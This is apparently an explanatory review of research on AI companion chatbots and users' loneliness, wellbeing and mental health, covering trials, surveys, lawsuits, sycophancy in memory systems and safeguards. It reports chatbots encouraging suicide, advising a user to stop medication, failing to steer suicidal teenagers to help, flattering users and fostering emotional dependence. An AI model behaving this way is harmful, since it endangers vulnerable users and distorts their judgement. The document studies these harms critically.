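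Zhu and colleagues ran a single short session and measured mood, self-esteem and loneliness, not self-compassion. An earlier study that they cite is closer to self-care. People who wrote supportive messages to a bot that displayed symptoms of depression became more willing to seek support for depression themselves, though they may not act on that willingness. Perhaps people who have just told a bot that there is no shame in asking for help find it harder to believe that they should be ashamed to ask.

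### Thirty students who credited Replika

Some users credit a companion with saving their lives. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2021 survey of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them wrote, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Of all the students, 18.1% described something like therapy, 23.6% described positive changes in how they acted or thought, and 36.7% reported no benefit.

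The thirty reports are good evidence that some students in crisis turned to Replika and felt that it helped. The students were describing their own experience, and they may well remember a conversation that calmed them. But some of the crises might have passed without Replika, as suicidal crises often do, and some of the students might have phoned a friend instead.

The 3% figure also doesn't measure how often Replika helps in a crisis. The thirty students volunteered the information, so we don't know how many others had been suicidal. If 60 of the 1,006 had been, half credited Replika, but if 300 had been, only a tenth did. The survey also could not reach anyone who had died, and it left out people who stopped using the app within a month.

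Maples and colleagues compare the thirty with a "Comparison Group" made up of the other 976 Replika users. This shows how the two groups differed. For example, 23% of the thirty mentioned feeling depressed, against 6% of the others. But because everyone in both groups used Replika, the comparison can't show what effect it had on the thirty.

The version of Replika they used in 2021 combined a language model with a library of 10,000 phrases developed from scripts by clinical psychologists. It also immediately referred users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. Some of the benefit may have come from these features, which another companion might lack.

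Julia Zimmerman and Alejandro Ruiz published a critical response in the same journal in November 2025. According to SOCKS's *Dr. Julia Zimmerman Response Featured in npj Mental Health Research*, a news item from Zimmerman's research group, they objected that the study accepted the company's account of Replika and left out how it was marketed and used. The Luddite's *A reply to Maples et al.'s reply to our reply* (2026), a hostile blog post by one of the critics, adds that many people come to Replika for romance or sex. It also reprints the response from Maples's team, who say they deliberately studied users, not advertising, and that their sample was 50% male and 37% female.

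The critics are right that readers should know why people chose the app, since users looking for romance may differ from other lonely students. But this doesn't discredit the thirty reports, because someone who installed Replika for romance could still have found it helpful on a terrible night.

Their complaint about how people have used the study is stronger. Maples said in an interview that her work "has proven" that companions can halt suicidal thoughts, which no survey of this kind could prove. When Kuyda discussed the study on a podcast, the host talked about reducing the number of suicides by "25% or more", a figure the survey doesn't support. 404 Media found that several users of Replika's Reddit forum had posted screenshots of the app encouraging suicide. Those posts can't show how often this happens either, but they deserve to be taken as seriously as the thirty favourable reports.

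### When the user looks after the app

Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues also studied Replika in *Too human and not human enough* (2022), and found much more harm. They searched Replika's Reddit forum for terms such as "depression", "lonely" and "therapist", and analysed 582 relevant posts from 2017 to 2021. Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, and some posts contained both. People chose whether to post on the forum, so these numbers don't show whether Replika harmed more people than it helped.

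The posts are more useful for understanding how the harm came about. Users arrived lonely, anxious or depressed, and Replika gave them some real support. It also wrote about its supposed worries and hopes, so they came to feel that it had needs they ought to meet. Some kept using it even when it made them feel worse. Laestadius and colleagues call this emotional dependence, a term psychologists use for people who can't leave a partner who is bad for them. It differs from dependence on gambling because these users worried that Replika would be lonely.

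When a companion seems to need care, users can end up looking after it instead of themselves. A woman might install one because she is worn out from looking after everyone else. If it tells her each night that it missed her, she has one more dependant, and may stay up to reassure it when she should be asleep.

Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, quote a Replika user who had realised that the companion's existence depended on their conversations. The user wanted to be sure it would be all right if they could no longer talk to it, and was so troubled that they had not spoken to it since. Knox and colleagues suggest, as hypotheses for others to test, that companions may do harm by making users feel protective of them and by having no natural end. One remedy they consider is to give the companion a happy ending, as with some Tamagotchis, 1990s digital pets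 that grew up and left with a partner instead of dying.

Vincent relied on the same protective feelings, but it took only a few minutes a day and the experiment ended after two weeks. Even so, one participant was angry about being made to worry when Vincent said it would delete part of its own software and then didn't reply. Caring for a chatbot may do some good in small amounts and become a burden when there is no limit, but none of these studies varied the amount of care.

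A companion can also draw people away from those who might look after them. The one Replika user in Capel and colleagues' study confided in Replika about problems with her friends because she didn't want to burden them or seem to be gossiping. She realised she was texting them less only when they asked where she had been. In Maples and colleagues' survey, 8% of the comparison group said Replika had displaced some of their contact with people, 23% said it had stimulated such contact, and 69% reported neither. The 8% may be too low, since the user in Capel and colleagues' study might have reported no change if her friends hadn't written to her.

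### Lost sleep, medication and delayed treatment

The evidence on lost sleep and compulsive use comes largely from what users write about themselves. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), teenagers who felt they relied too much on companions described losing sleep and falling behind at school. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reports that some users treated characters as caregivers or parents, and that some had trouble remembering whether a past conversation was with a chatbot or a person. Teenagers who confide in a parent-like character at night may be slower to go to their own parents for help.

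Poor sleep and low mood can also lead to heavy use. A boy who chats until three in the morning, for example, may have opened the app because he couldn't sleep. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on generative AI. A desire for company or escape helped explain the link.

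The same review reports a survey of 3,466 US adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. This is worrying, but the figure depends on how they interpreted the conversations. Some may have counted a clumsy reply as encouragement, while others may not have recognised real encouragement. Researchers could check this by asking permission to read the messages.

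The clearest evidence of chatbot users stopping their medication comes from individual cases. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Eugene Torres, the accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, gave up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication on ChatGPT's advice. We can't tell from his case how often this happens, or whether chatbots more often persuade people to keep taking their medicine.

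Delayed treatment is harder to detect, because nothing visible happens when someone decides not to call a doctor. If a companion makes a depressed man feel slightly better every evening, he may put off an appointment for a year without realising that the app is the reason. He might equally go sooner because the companion kept suggesting it. To find out, researchers would need to compare how long users and similar non-users wait between first symptoms and first appointment. The limited evidence so far is more encouraging than worrying. The thirty students in Maples and colleagues' survey were more likely than the others to seek guidance from academic counsellors, and the Headspace members whom Callahan and colleagues surveyed wanted a chatbot in addition to human care, not in place of it. But Headspace also sells therapy, so people who have stopped looking for human help are probably underrepresented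 among its members.

### Two deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google later that year. In US Senate testimony quoted by The Luddite, she said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it wasn't human or that he needed to talk to a person who could help, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult. In January 2026, the companies told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle.

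Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later began confiding in it. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had deepened his isolation and contributed to his death. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025.

Neither a complaint nor a settlement establishes that a chatbot caused a death, and Knox and colleagues write only of suicides "allegedly caused in part" by such relationships. As with the thirty students who credited Replika with helping them, nobody can observe what would have happened without the app. But saved conversations can show whether the system directed a young person in danger towards help. A company can be at fault if its system failed to do this, even if it is uncertain whether doing so would have saved the young person's life.

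### Chatbots built for treatment

Most of the trials in which chatbots relieved depression tested chatbots designed to deliver therapy, rather than companions, although people who defend companions sometimes cite them. According to *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, randomised trials are more common for therapy chatbots, while the evidence on companions more often comes from observational studies or interviews.

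Woebot, for example, delivered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Its users mostly chose from prepared replies. Lee and colleagues describe an early trial in which young adults who said they had depression or anxiety either used Woebot for two weeks or received an e-book about depression. Depression improved only in the Woebot group. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, another review, puts the effect at 0.44 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average Woebot user ended up less depressed than about 67% of the e-book group.

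A more recent trial, reported in 2025 by researchers at Dartmouth College, tested a generative chatbot called Therabot, which is closer to a modern companion. The researchers had trained it on therapy conversations written for the purpose. They enrolled 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, people with access to Therabot had improved considerably more than people on a waiting list. That is an easy comparison to beat, because people on a waiting list get neither attention nor the hope that comes with starting treatment. Still, the result is good evidence that a language model can help people with these conditions when researchers design it to do so.

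Replika or an ordinary ChatGPT conversation may not have the same effect as Therabot. Therabot's developers chose what it should teach, the participants had particular problems that it was meant to treat, and staff monitored the conversations and could step in. A companion may run on a similar language model without any of these conditions. The review that discusses Woebot also concludes that results depend on clinical design, not on the technology itself. It cites a test in which none of 29 commercially available chatbots responded adequately to a crisis. Laws in some places now require companions to do so.

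Therapy also aims to give people skills that they can use without the therapist, so it succeeds when a patient recovers and leaves, whereas a company that sells companion subscriptions loses a customer. A companion's developers could still choose to help users need it less. Some users reach that point on their own, like the one in Eom and Renner's study who deleted a therapy-style chat after six months. A trial of a four-week treatment can't show what happens to people who use a product with no planned end.

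## Are users better off after weeks and months?

A companion used indefinitely could make someone feel better every evening without leaving them better off after a year. Researchers have measured loneliness and wellbeing after single conversations, several weeks and a year, and the results are less favourable over longer periods. But the evidence on the shorter periods comes mainly from experiments, while the year-long evidence comes from people who decided for themselves how much to use a chatbot.

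### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, tested whether a short conversation relieves loneliness. People spent fifteen minutes chatting with an AI, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing, and answered three standard questions about how lonely they felt. For some of those who chatted with the AI, it pretended to be human. According to a business school's summary, Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, the researchers built the chatbot on GPT-3, made it caring and friendly, and gave it a memory of the last 40 messages.

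Talking to the chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube. People also got more relief than they had expected. In a further study that lasted a week, De Freitas and colleagues found that participants repeatedly felt less lonely after using an AI companion.

This is good evidence that the chats bring real short-term relief. It doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend, because the human chat partner was a stranger recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Fifteen minutes of typing to a stranger lacks most of what people value in company. The week-long study measured how people felt just after each chat, so it shows that the relief can happen repeatedly but not that it builds up over time.

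### Two to four weeks

In a trial at the University of British Columbia, 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting another new student, chatting with an AI "friend" called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% in each of the other groups. Writing a sentence a day probably does little for loneliness, so the 2% may be roughly what would have happened anyway as students settled in, in which case chatting with Sam had no effect on loneliness.

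The researchers registered their plan in advance (Li, 2025, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*), so they are less likely to have picked out a convenient result afterwards. Sam was also a fair test of a supportive chatbot. It ran on GPT-4o mini with instructions to listen actively and show empathy, and its messages expressed more empathy than the students' messages to each other. Students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but these improvements didn't make them less lonely.

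The comparison favoured the human partner in one respect. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the paired students had met briefly in person before they started texting, and that a third of them swapped contact details at the end. So the alternative to Sam was a possible new friend on the same campus, who might suggest a study group or a party. Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, thinks AI companions could still be valuable for people with fewer chances to meet others, such as elderly adults, but the trial didn't include anyone like that.

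*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and longer trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments made a significant difference to loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use.

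Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than using none. It shows only that the kind of chatbot conversation made little difference on average over a month. People who chose to use the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. The researchers didn't assign anyone to heavier use, so the trial can't show that heavier use caused these differences, though news reports often present them as its main finding. Lonely people may have used the chatbot more because they had more free evenings.

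Guingrich and Graziano also surveyed participants several times in a randomised study, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Any influence on people's social lives seemed to depend on how human they thought the chatbot was.

### Giving up AI for two weeks

These trials gave people a chatbot they might never have chosen. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took AI away from people who already used it. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked whether anyone had sent ChatGPT a message from another device.

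Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in that group ended up less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group, where 50% would mean no difference. The fourteen-day group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Their mood, broader wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly.

About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. So the extra loneliness probably didn't come from replacing friends with an artificial one. Some participants said that during the break they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. If Ruth asks her sister instead of ChatGPT how long to roast a leg of lamb, she gets the answer and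 perhaps twenty minutes of conversation as well.

This explanation is plausible, but only 7.7% of the fourteen-day group's written comments mentioned turning to people for help or company they would have sought from AI. About as many comments described little or no change in participants' social lives (42.3%) as described an improvement (41.5%). Other participants credited more free time or less distraction, which people might also notice if they gave up television.

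The effect on loneliness is also small enough for ordinary flaws in the experiment to matter. Participants knew what they were giving up and could earn $80 for fourteen days, compared with $5.71 for one day, so some may have reported the benefits they thought the researchers expected. About 86% of the fourteen-day group finished the final survey, against 74% of the one-day group. If the one-day participants who dropped out were less lonely than those who stayed, the fourteen-day group would look less lonely than it should. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure and got similar results.

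Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered again. The fourteen-day group said they were still using AI less, but usage records from people who shared them showed no significant difference. The fourteen-day group may have kept up some of the social habits they formed during the break. The groups may also no longer have been comparable, because nearly a third of the original participants were missing by then.

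Nobody has yet run this experiment with companion users, and the result could be quite different for someone attached to a companion. To qualify, participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and a person who regards a chatbot as a partner might refuse any such offer. Giving up a companion could free more time for other people than giving up a writing assistant does, but would also remove a source of comfort.

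### Following people for a year

No experiment on loneliness has lasted as long as many companion relationships. To study longer periods, researchers have to compare people who made different choices about using companions.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times at four-month intervals. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys. In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes, which included asking for advice about life decisions as well as seeking company.

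People who felt more emotionally isolated at one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next. When their use had increased, they also tended to feel more isolated four months later. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and similar in size. He warned against calling the pattern a "spiral", because something else in people's lives might make them both lonelier and more likely to use chatbots.

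The second link, from chatbot use to later loneliness, is less certain than the first. It appeared when the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Perhaps chatbots affect a passing sense of isolation without affecting how connected people are. But the analyses were exploratory, and when researchers try several measures, one may show a link by chance.

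Folk and Dunn asked about some events that could explain both changes, such as moving house, breaking up or becoming a parent. None of these events was followed by an increase in social chatbot use, which makes them less likely explanations. Other causes, such as slowly worsening depression, could still produce the pattern.

The other year-long survey followed people who already used a companion app. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 331 were still using chatbots, and their attachment had, if anything, grown. Among them, the number who described their relationship with chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 in the first survey to 217 in the second.

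How intensively people had used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. Zhang and colleagues found an indirect link instead, through time spent with other people. In the second survey, people whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each standard deviation of time with others, in turn, went with wellbeing about 0.14 higher. The indirect link is the product of the two:

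−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This effect is tiny, since even someone whose use was two standard deviations above average would score only about 0.05 standard deviations lower by this route. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey. The large survey of Claude users described earlier also found almost no connection between how much people used AI and how satisfied they were with their lives.

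### What people posted before and after

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, avoided questionnaires by looking at what people wrote. They collected Reddit posts by 1,984 Replika users from the year before and the year after each person first posted in a Replika forum. They matched these people with 5,657 who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa and 6,770 ordinary Reddit users, choosing people who had previously written in similar ways and shown similar signs of distress. Then they compared how each group had changed:

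effect = (change among Replika users) − (change in the comparison group)

This subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general rise in gloomy posts one winter. Software trained on mental health forums estimated how often each person's posts expressed loneliness, suicidal thoughts and other kinds of distress.

Replika users expressed loneliness 106% more than the comparison with voice-assistant users would predict, and 63% more than the comparison with ordinary users would. For suicidal thoughts, the figures were 28% and 38%. These percentages are alarming, but percentages can look large when something is rare, and the differences in loneliness were only 0.19 and 0.14 standard deviations. Some results were favourable. For example, Replika users wrote more about other people and expressed less anxiety than the voice-assistant group.

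The before-and-after figures also suggest that the Replika users did not become much lonelier. Their expressions of loneliness seem to have risen by only about 3%, while the comparison groups' fell by about 47% and 30%. Replika may have prevented its users from recovering as others did. But the difference could also be regression to the mean, because the researchers had to match lonely Replika users with people from the other groups who had written unusually lonely posts that year. Replika users may be lonelier in general, in which case their loneliness that year was closer to its usual level and would have fallen less.

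Another problem is that someone's first post in a Replika forum doesn't necessarily mark when they began using the app, and people may post there because they have begun to struggle. They are also likely to mention loneliness in such a forum, as one user did when asking whether Replika could help now that they were losing friends. A rise in such language may therefore partly reflect people having a new place to discuss loneliness they already felt.

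### Confiding and wellbeing

The most widely reported survey concerns people who confide in companions. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues questioned 1,131 adult Character.AI users in the US. They averaged six ratings, including life satisfaction, loneliness and sense of belonging, into a wellbeing score.

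Overall, people who used chatbots more intensively had higher wellbeing. But people who used them mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than people who used them equally intensively for other reasons. This difference was about as large as the one between single people and people in a relationship.

Self-disclosure had a different relationship with wellbeing in the two groups. Among people who used chatbots mainly for entertainment, work or curiosity, those more willing to disclose personal things had slightly higher wellbeing, by 0.08 for each standard deviation of willingness. For those who mainly wanted companionship, the relationship was lower by 0.38:

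0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30

In this second group, people who were more willing to confide had lower wellbeing. Only 11.8% of participants, or about 133 people, were in the group, having named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. When the researchers instead identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots, the group included about half the sample and the difference was no longer significant.

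Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), an article from the researchers' own university, reports that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". The survey can't show this because participants answered it only once, and they may have confided because they already felt bad.

The disclosures make the second explanation quite likely. Among the chats that participants shared with researchers, 61% of those with the most personal disclosures were about emotional distress, 18% about suicidal thoughts and 17.5% about substance use. People who are content with their lives have less of this to confide. Researchers can adjust for age or relationship status, but not easily for how much trouble someone has to talk about. Zhang and colleagues say their data cannot establish a cause.

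The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues is a better test because it randomly assigned some people to personal conversations and others to non-personal ones. If confiding in a chatbot did substantial harm within a month, the first group should have ended up lonelier than the second, but it was not significantly lonelier. Assigned conversations may be less intimate than ones people seek out themselves, and a month may be too short for harm to appear. Still, the experimental evidence does not support the idea that confiding itself makes people lonely.

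### Who gains and who loses

People with few friends might gain most from a companion, since it has less company to replace, or lose most, if it stops them looking for friends. In the *Nature Human Behaviour* survey, people with fewer relatives and friends to confide in were more likely to use chatbots for companionship and more willing to tell them personal things.

Judging by the published figures, more intensive chatbot use went with higher wellbeing, especially among people with few confidants, although the Stanford article says it went with low wellbeing in that group. Across the whole sample, wellbeing was about 0.25 higher for each standard deviation of intensity. The figure was about 0.36 for someone whose circle of confidants was one standard deviation smaller than average, and about 0.14 for someone whose circle was one standard deviation larger. The number of confidants made no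 meaningful difference to how using chatbots specifically for companionship related to wellbeing. People with few close ties had lower wellbeing whether or not they used a chatbot as a companion.

None of this shows that isolated people benefit from heavy use, since people with the energy to chat every day may also be happier than those without it. But the survey gives no good reason to think that companions harm isolated people most.

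How long someone has used AI may matter more than how much they use it each day. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people with older ChatGPT accounts gained more from the fourteen-day break, while how much they used it each day made no difference. This may be because long-standing users had stopped asking other people for help in more areas of life, or just because they were early adopters, who could differ from other people in many ways.

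Yuan and colleagues interviewed 15 companion users in the US and found that the same kinds of people, and sometimes the same person, both benefited and suffered from using one. Many had turned to a companion because they were isolated, and some used it to practise talking to others. As they grew more attached, some withdrew, partly because they feared being judged for having an AI companion and partly because real relationships had come to feel demanding. One woman credited Replika with showing her that she rushed into decisions, but also felt that it didn't fully understand her. A man said his chatbot told him to look for more people to be with, "but then there was no one with me", though someone who had friends but had neglected them could have acted on that advice the same evening.

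Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Amplifier Effect* that outcomes differ so much because AI offers users little resistance, and so intensifies the emotional state they are already in. They interviewed 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, recruited from a Chinese-language online community, for more than 62 hours in total. If they are right, flirting with an AI boyfriend might make a confident woman more confident with other people, but make it easier for a woman who has given up on people to avoid them.

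The idea that companions amplify users' moods fits what earlier tests found about models, since a companion that tends to agree will agree with users whether they are hopeful or despairing. But interviews can't show whether the AI has this effect or none. Some people who are doing badly would get worse without a companion, and some who are doing well would keep improving, but people in either group may attribute the change to the companion. All 30 interviewees were still in these relationships, so the study missed people who had tried one and left.

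Amplification would be detectable in randomised trials, even those that found no average effect. Suppose a companion moved everyone who started out happier than average up by 0.3 standard deviations and everyone else down by the same amount. The average wouldn't change, but the spread of scores would grow by about 25%. Researchers could use existing data to check whether scores vary more among chatbot users than in a comparison group.

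### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

Users' wellbeing can also depend on company decisions they have no say in. In February 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, suddenly removed erotic role-play from the app. Pang and colleagues describe how users wrote about grief like that of losing a human partner, while moderators of the app's main Reddit forum pinned suicide hotline numbers. After the backlash, Luka restored the feature for existing users. Protests similarly led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o in 2025.

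Users can feel a loss when a companion changes, even if it doesn't disappear. Some people in the community Pang and colleagues studied grieved when an update erased a partner's memory or seemed to change its personality. A Japanese man who had married an AI hologram in 2018 later had trouble communicating with it because of software changes. The fear of losing a companion can also be a burden. One interviewee, four months into a relationship, said she had trembled at the thought of losing her AI partner "to the edicts of the platform". The AI told her that nothing bad could happen to them, but it had no basis for that reassurance.

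This distress shows how attached people were, but we can infer little from it about whether the relationship had been good or bad for them. People suffer when they give up cigarettes or leave a bad marriage, and they also grieve for good friends. The accounts come mainly from forums, so nobody knows what share of users felt this way or for how long.

The participants in Zhao and colleagues' experiment became slightly less lonely without AI, but their situation was very different from that of Replika users in February 2023. They had agreed to stop, knew when they could start again and were mostly giving up a practical tool. The Replika users had no warning and no reason to expect that the partner they knew would come back.

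Such losses may also have affected research on companions. Yuan and colleagues identified their Replika users from posts made between January 2023 and February 2025, and Luka removed the feature soon after that period began. Some of the loneliness and suicidal language in those posts may be a reaction to the removal. That would be a harm of depending on a company's product, but it wouldn't show that talking to Replika makes people lonely.

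Researchers could learn more from the next abrupt change. When Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, for instance, users just under 18 lost their companions while those just over 18 kept them. The two groups would otherwise have been very similar, so comparing their loneliness over the following months could have come close to an experiment.

### Why relief may not last

The short-term and long-term findings can both be true. Suppose a woman's loneliness is normally 50 on a scale of 100, and a chat with her companion brings it down to 40 for two hours each evening. Over a waking day of 16 hours, her average falls only slightly:

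50 − 10 × 2/16 = 48.75

A researcher would find a large improvement if they questioned her right after a chat, but almost none if they asked her about the past month.

Now suppose that chatting every evening leads her to see her friends less, which raises her loneliness by two points all day. Her average becomes 50.75, a little higher than if she had never installed the app, although every chat still gives her the same relief. These numbers are invented, but the pattern would explain why people feel better after using a chatbot while some studies find that users are slightly lonelier months later.

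The second step, in which chatting replaces time with people, is less certain. Zhao and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence for it, but it mostly concerns practical use. In the British Columbia trial, students who chatted with Sam did not become lonelier over two weeks. Chatting might take longer than that to replace time with people, or do so only for those who form a strong attachment.

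Even without displacement, a chatbot may lack something that relieves loneliness for longer. The British Columbia students received more empathy from Sam than from each other, but offered much less in return. Li suggests that people feel they matter when they can support someone else. This fits the earlier finding that people felt less lonely after helping an AI agent. That finding also suggests that the recipient need not be human if users believe their help is useful. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist, gave Fortune (2026) another possible explanation, that conversations with a chatbot don't give people the sense of being known by another person. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could compare a chatbot that only gives support with one that also asks for it, over several months rather than two weeks.

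Users can't easily notice this pattern themselves. The woman in the example feels ten points better within minutes of opening the app, while the two-point rise happens over months and could have many causes. She could sincerely say that her companion makes her less lonely, and her experience each evening would seem to confirm it.

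## Which safeguards have been tried, and do they work?

Some developers and lawmakers have tried to protect users who can't easily notice that a companion is harming them. Their measures address different harms. For example, referring someone to a crisis line doesn't make a companion less flattering, and a less flattering companion may still keep people up late at night.

### Asking before agreeing

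If Ruth has a bad evening with her sister and tells her AI companion that her sister never respects her, the companion could ask what happened before it sympathises. It could also suggest how the evening might have looked to her sister. Either reply might keep Ruth from forming a lasting judgement of her sister based on one evening.

The experiments on political opinions and everyday decisions suggest that this can work, at least within a single conversation. But participants saw the chatbot that questioned their political views as biased, so some users would probably stop using a companion that behaved the same way. A neutral companion may not help much either, because people may take its replies as approval.

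Developers also can't rely on telling a model to challenge users. In a trial by Nepal and colleagues, a career chatbot was instructed to do this but rarely did. Making the companion an adviser instead of a friend might help, since Kelley and Riedl found that models giving advice questioned users more when given personal details about them.

Presenting the sister's side is harder because the companion doesn't know what happened. If it tells Ruth that her sister was stuck in traffic, it is making up a fact, but it can honestly ask whether she might have been.

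### Repairing the memory

Researchers have made more measurable progress with memory. Bensal and colleagues traced much of the sycophancy in memory systems to how those systems extract notes, and tried three changes to one such system, Mem0. The first was a warning to the model that its notes might record opinions or misconceptions. The second passed the assistant's replies to the extraction step as if the user had written them, so that the system would keep the assistant's corrections. The third replaced the notes with a prose summary of what the user and the assistant had said.

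They then counted how often the model gave up a correct answer for the simulated user's wrong one. They separately tested whether the system still remembered what it should, using 1,986 questions about long conversations.

| Version of Mem0 | Switched to the user's view on moral questions | Switched on science and medical questions | Correct on the memory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
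| Warning added | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's replies included | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summaries instead of notes | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

Summaries cut switching on moral questions by more than two thirds without worsening the system's recall. The extracted note left out Ruth's admission that her sister had driven her to hospital, but a summary might have kept it.

The result is still about twice the 6.1% that Bensal and colleagues found when the model had the whole conversation. They also expect the method to work less well as a history grows, because its summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old. This is a serious limitation for a companion that someone has used for years. When the assistant's replies were included, the system tended to record the user's mistake and the assistant's correction as one confused opinion held by the user. All these tests used simulated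 users, so they don't show whether real people would receive better advice or act on it.

Several products let users read or correct the memory. This should help when people use the feature, since retractions by the simulated users greatly reduced sycophancy. But Ruth would have to find the note about her sister and realise it had affected the advice about her wedding. A companion could make this easier by showing the note beside the advice, with the date and the remark it came from. She could then see that the advice was based on something she had typed in anger seven weeks earlier.

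### Ratings and revenue

Developers can also train models to be less sycophantic. Bensal and colleagues mention earlier work that retrained only selected parts of a model or chose its training data more carefully. Anthropic thinks its work on the problem may partly explain why Claude became less sycophantic during 2026.

A company that does this may have to accept lower ratings, since users gave above-average ratings to conversations with the potential to distort their judgement. It may also lose customers, though the evidence on whether users prefer flattery is mixed. As a hypothetical example, if each month an honest companion kept only 97 of every 100 subscribers that a flattering one would have kept, it would have about 31% fewer subscribers after a year (1 − 0.97¹²).

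Replika shows how a company's income can come to depend on users' attachment. Muldoon and Mullally cite a 2023 company figure that about 60% of Replika's 500,000 paying users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Kuyda told Rödder that only a small number of people use Replika for romance. Both statements could be true, because 60% of paying users is about 300,000 people, or about 1% of the 30 million who have signed up.

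### Reminders to stop

In July 2026, Anthropic launched Reflect, a tool to help people decide how they want to use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026), it summarises a user's topics and habits over up to a year. It also occasionally asks questions, such as what the user wants to keep doing personally "even if Claude could do it faster", and offers to discuss the answer. Users can set quiet hours and ask for a reminder after a chosen amount of time each day. According to Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, users can always carry on despite either setting.

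These features mainly address habitual use, which some Claude users reported in Anthropic's survey, and do much less about sycophancy. Reflect might show someone who asks Claude to judge every family quarrel that relationships were her main topic, but nothing in Anthropic's description suggests it would show her how often Claude had taken her side. Reflect also requires Claude's memory to be turned on, and stored information about users made models more sycophantic in several tests.

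The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much* reports a different objection from TechCrunch, that Reflect is "quietly selling you on AI" because a list of everything Claude has done for someone makes it seem indispensable. Some of the features support this reading. For example, Reflect can suggest uses of Claude that a person hasn't tried, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic's new Claude Reflect is basically Spotify Wrapped crossed with Digital Wellbeing* (2026).

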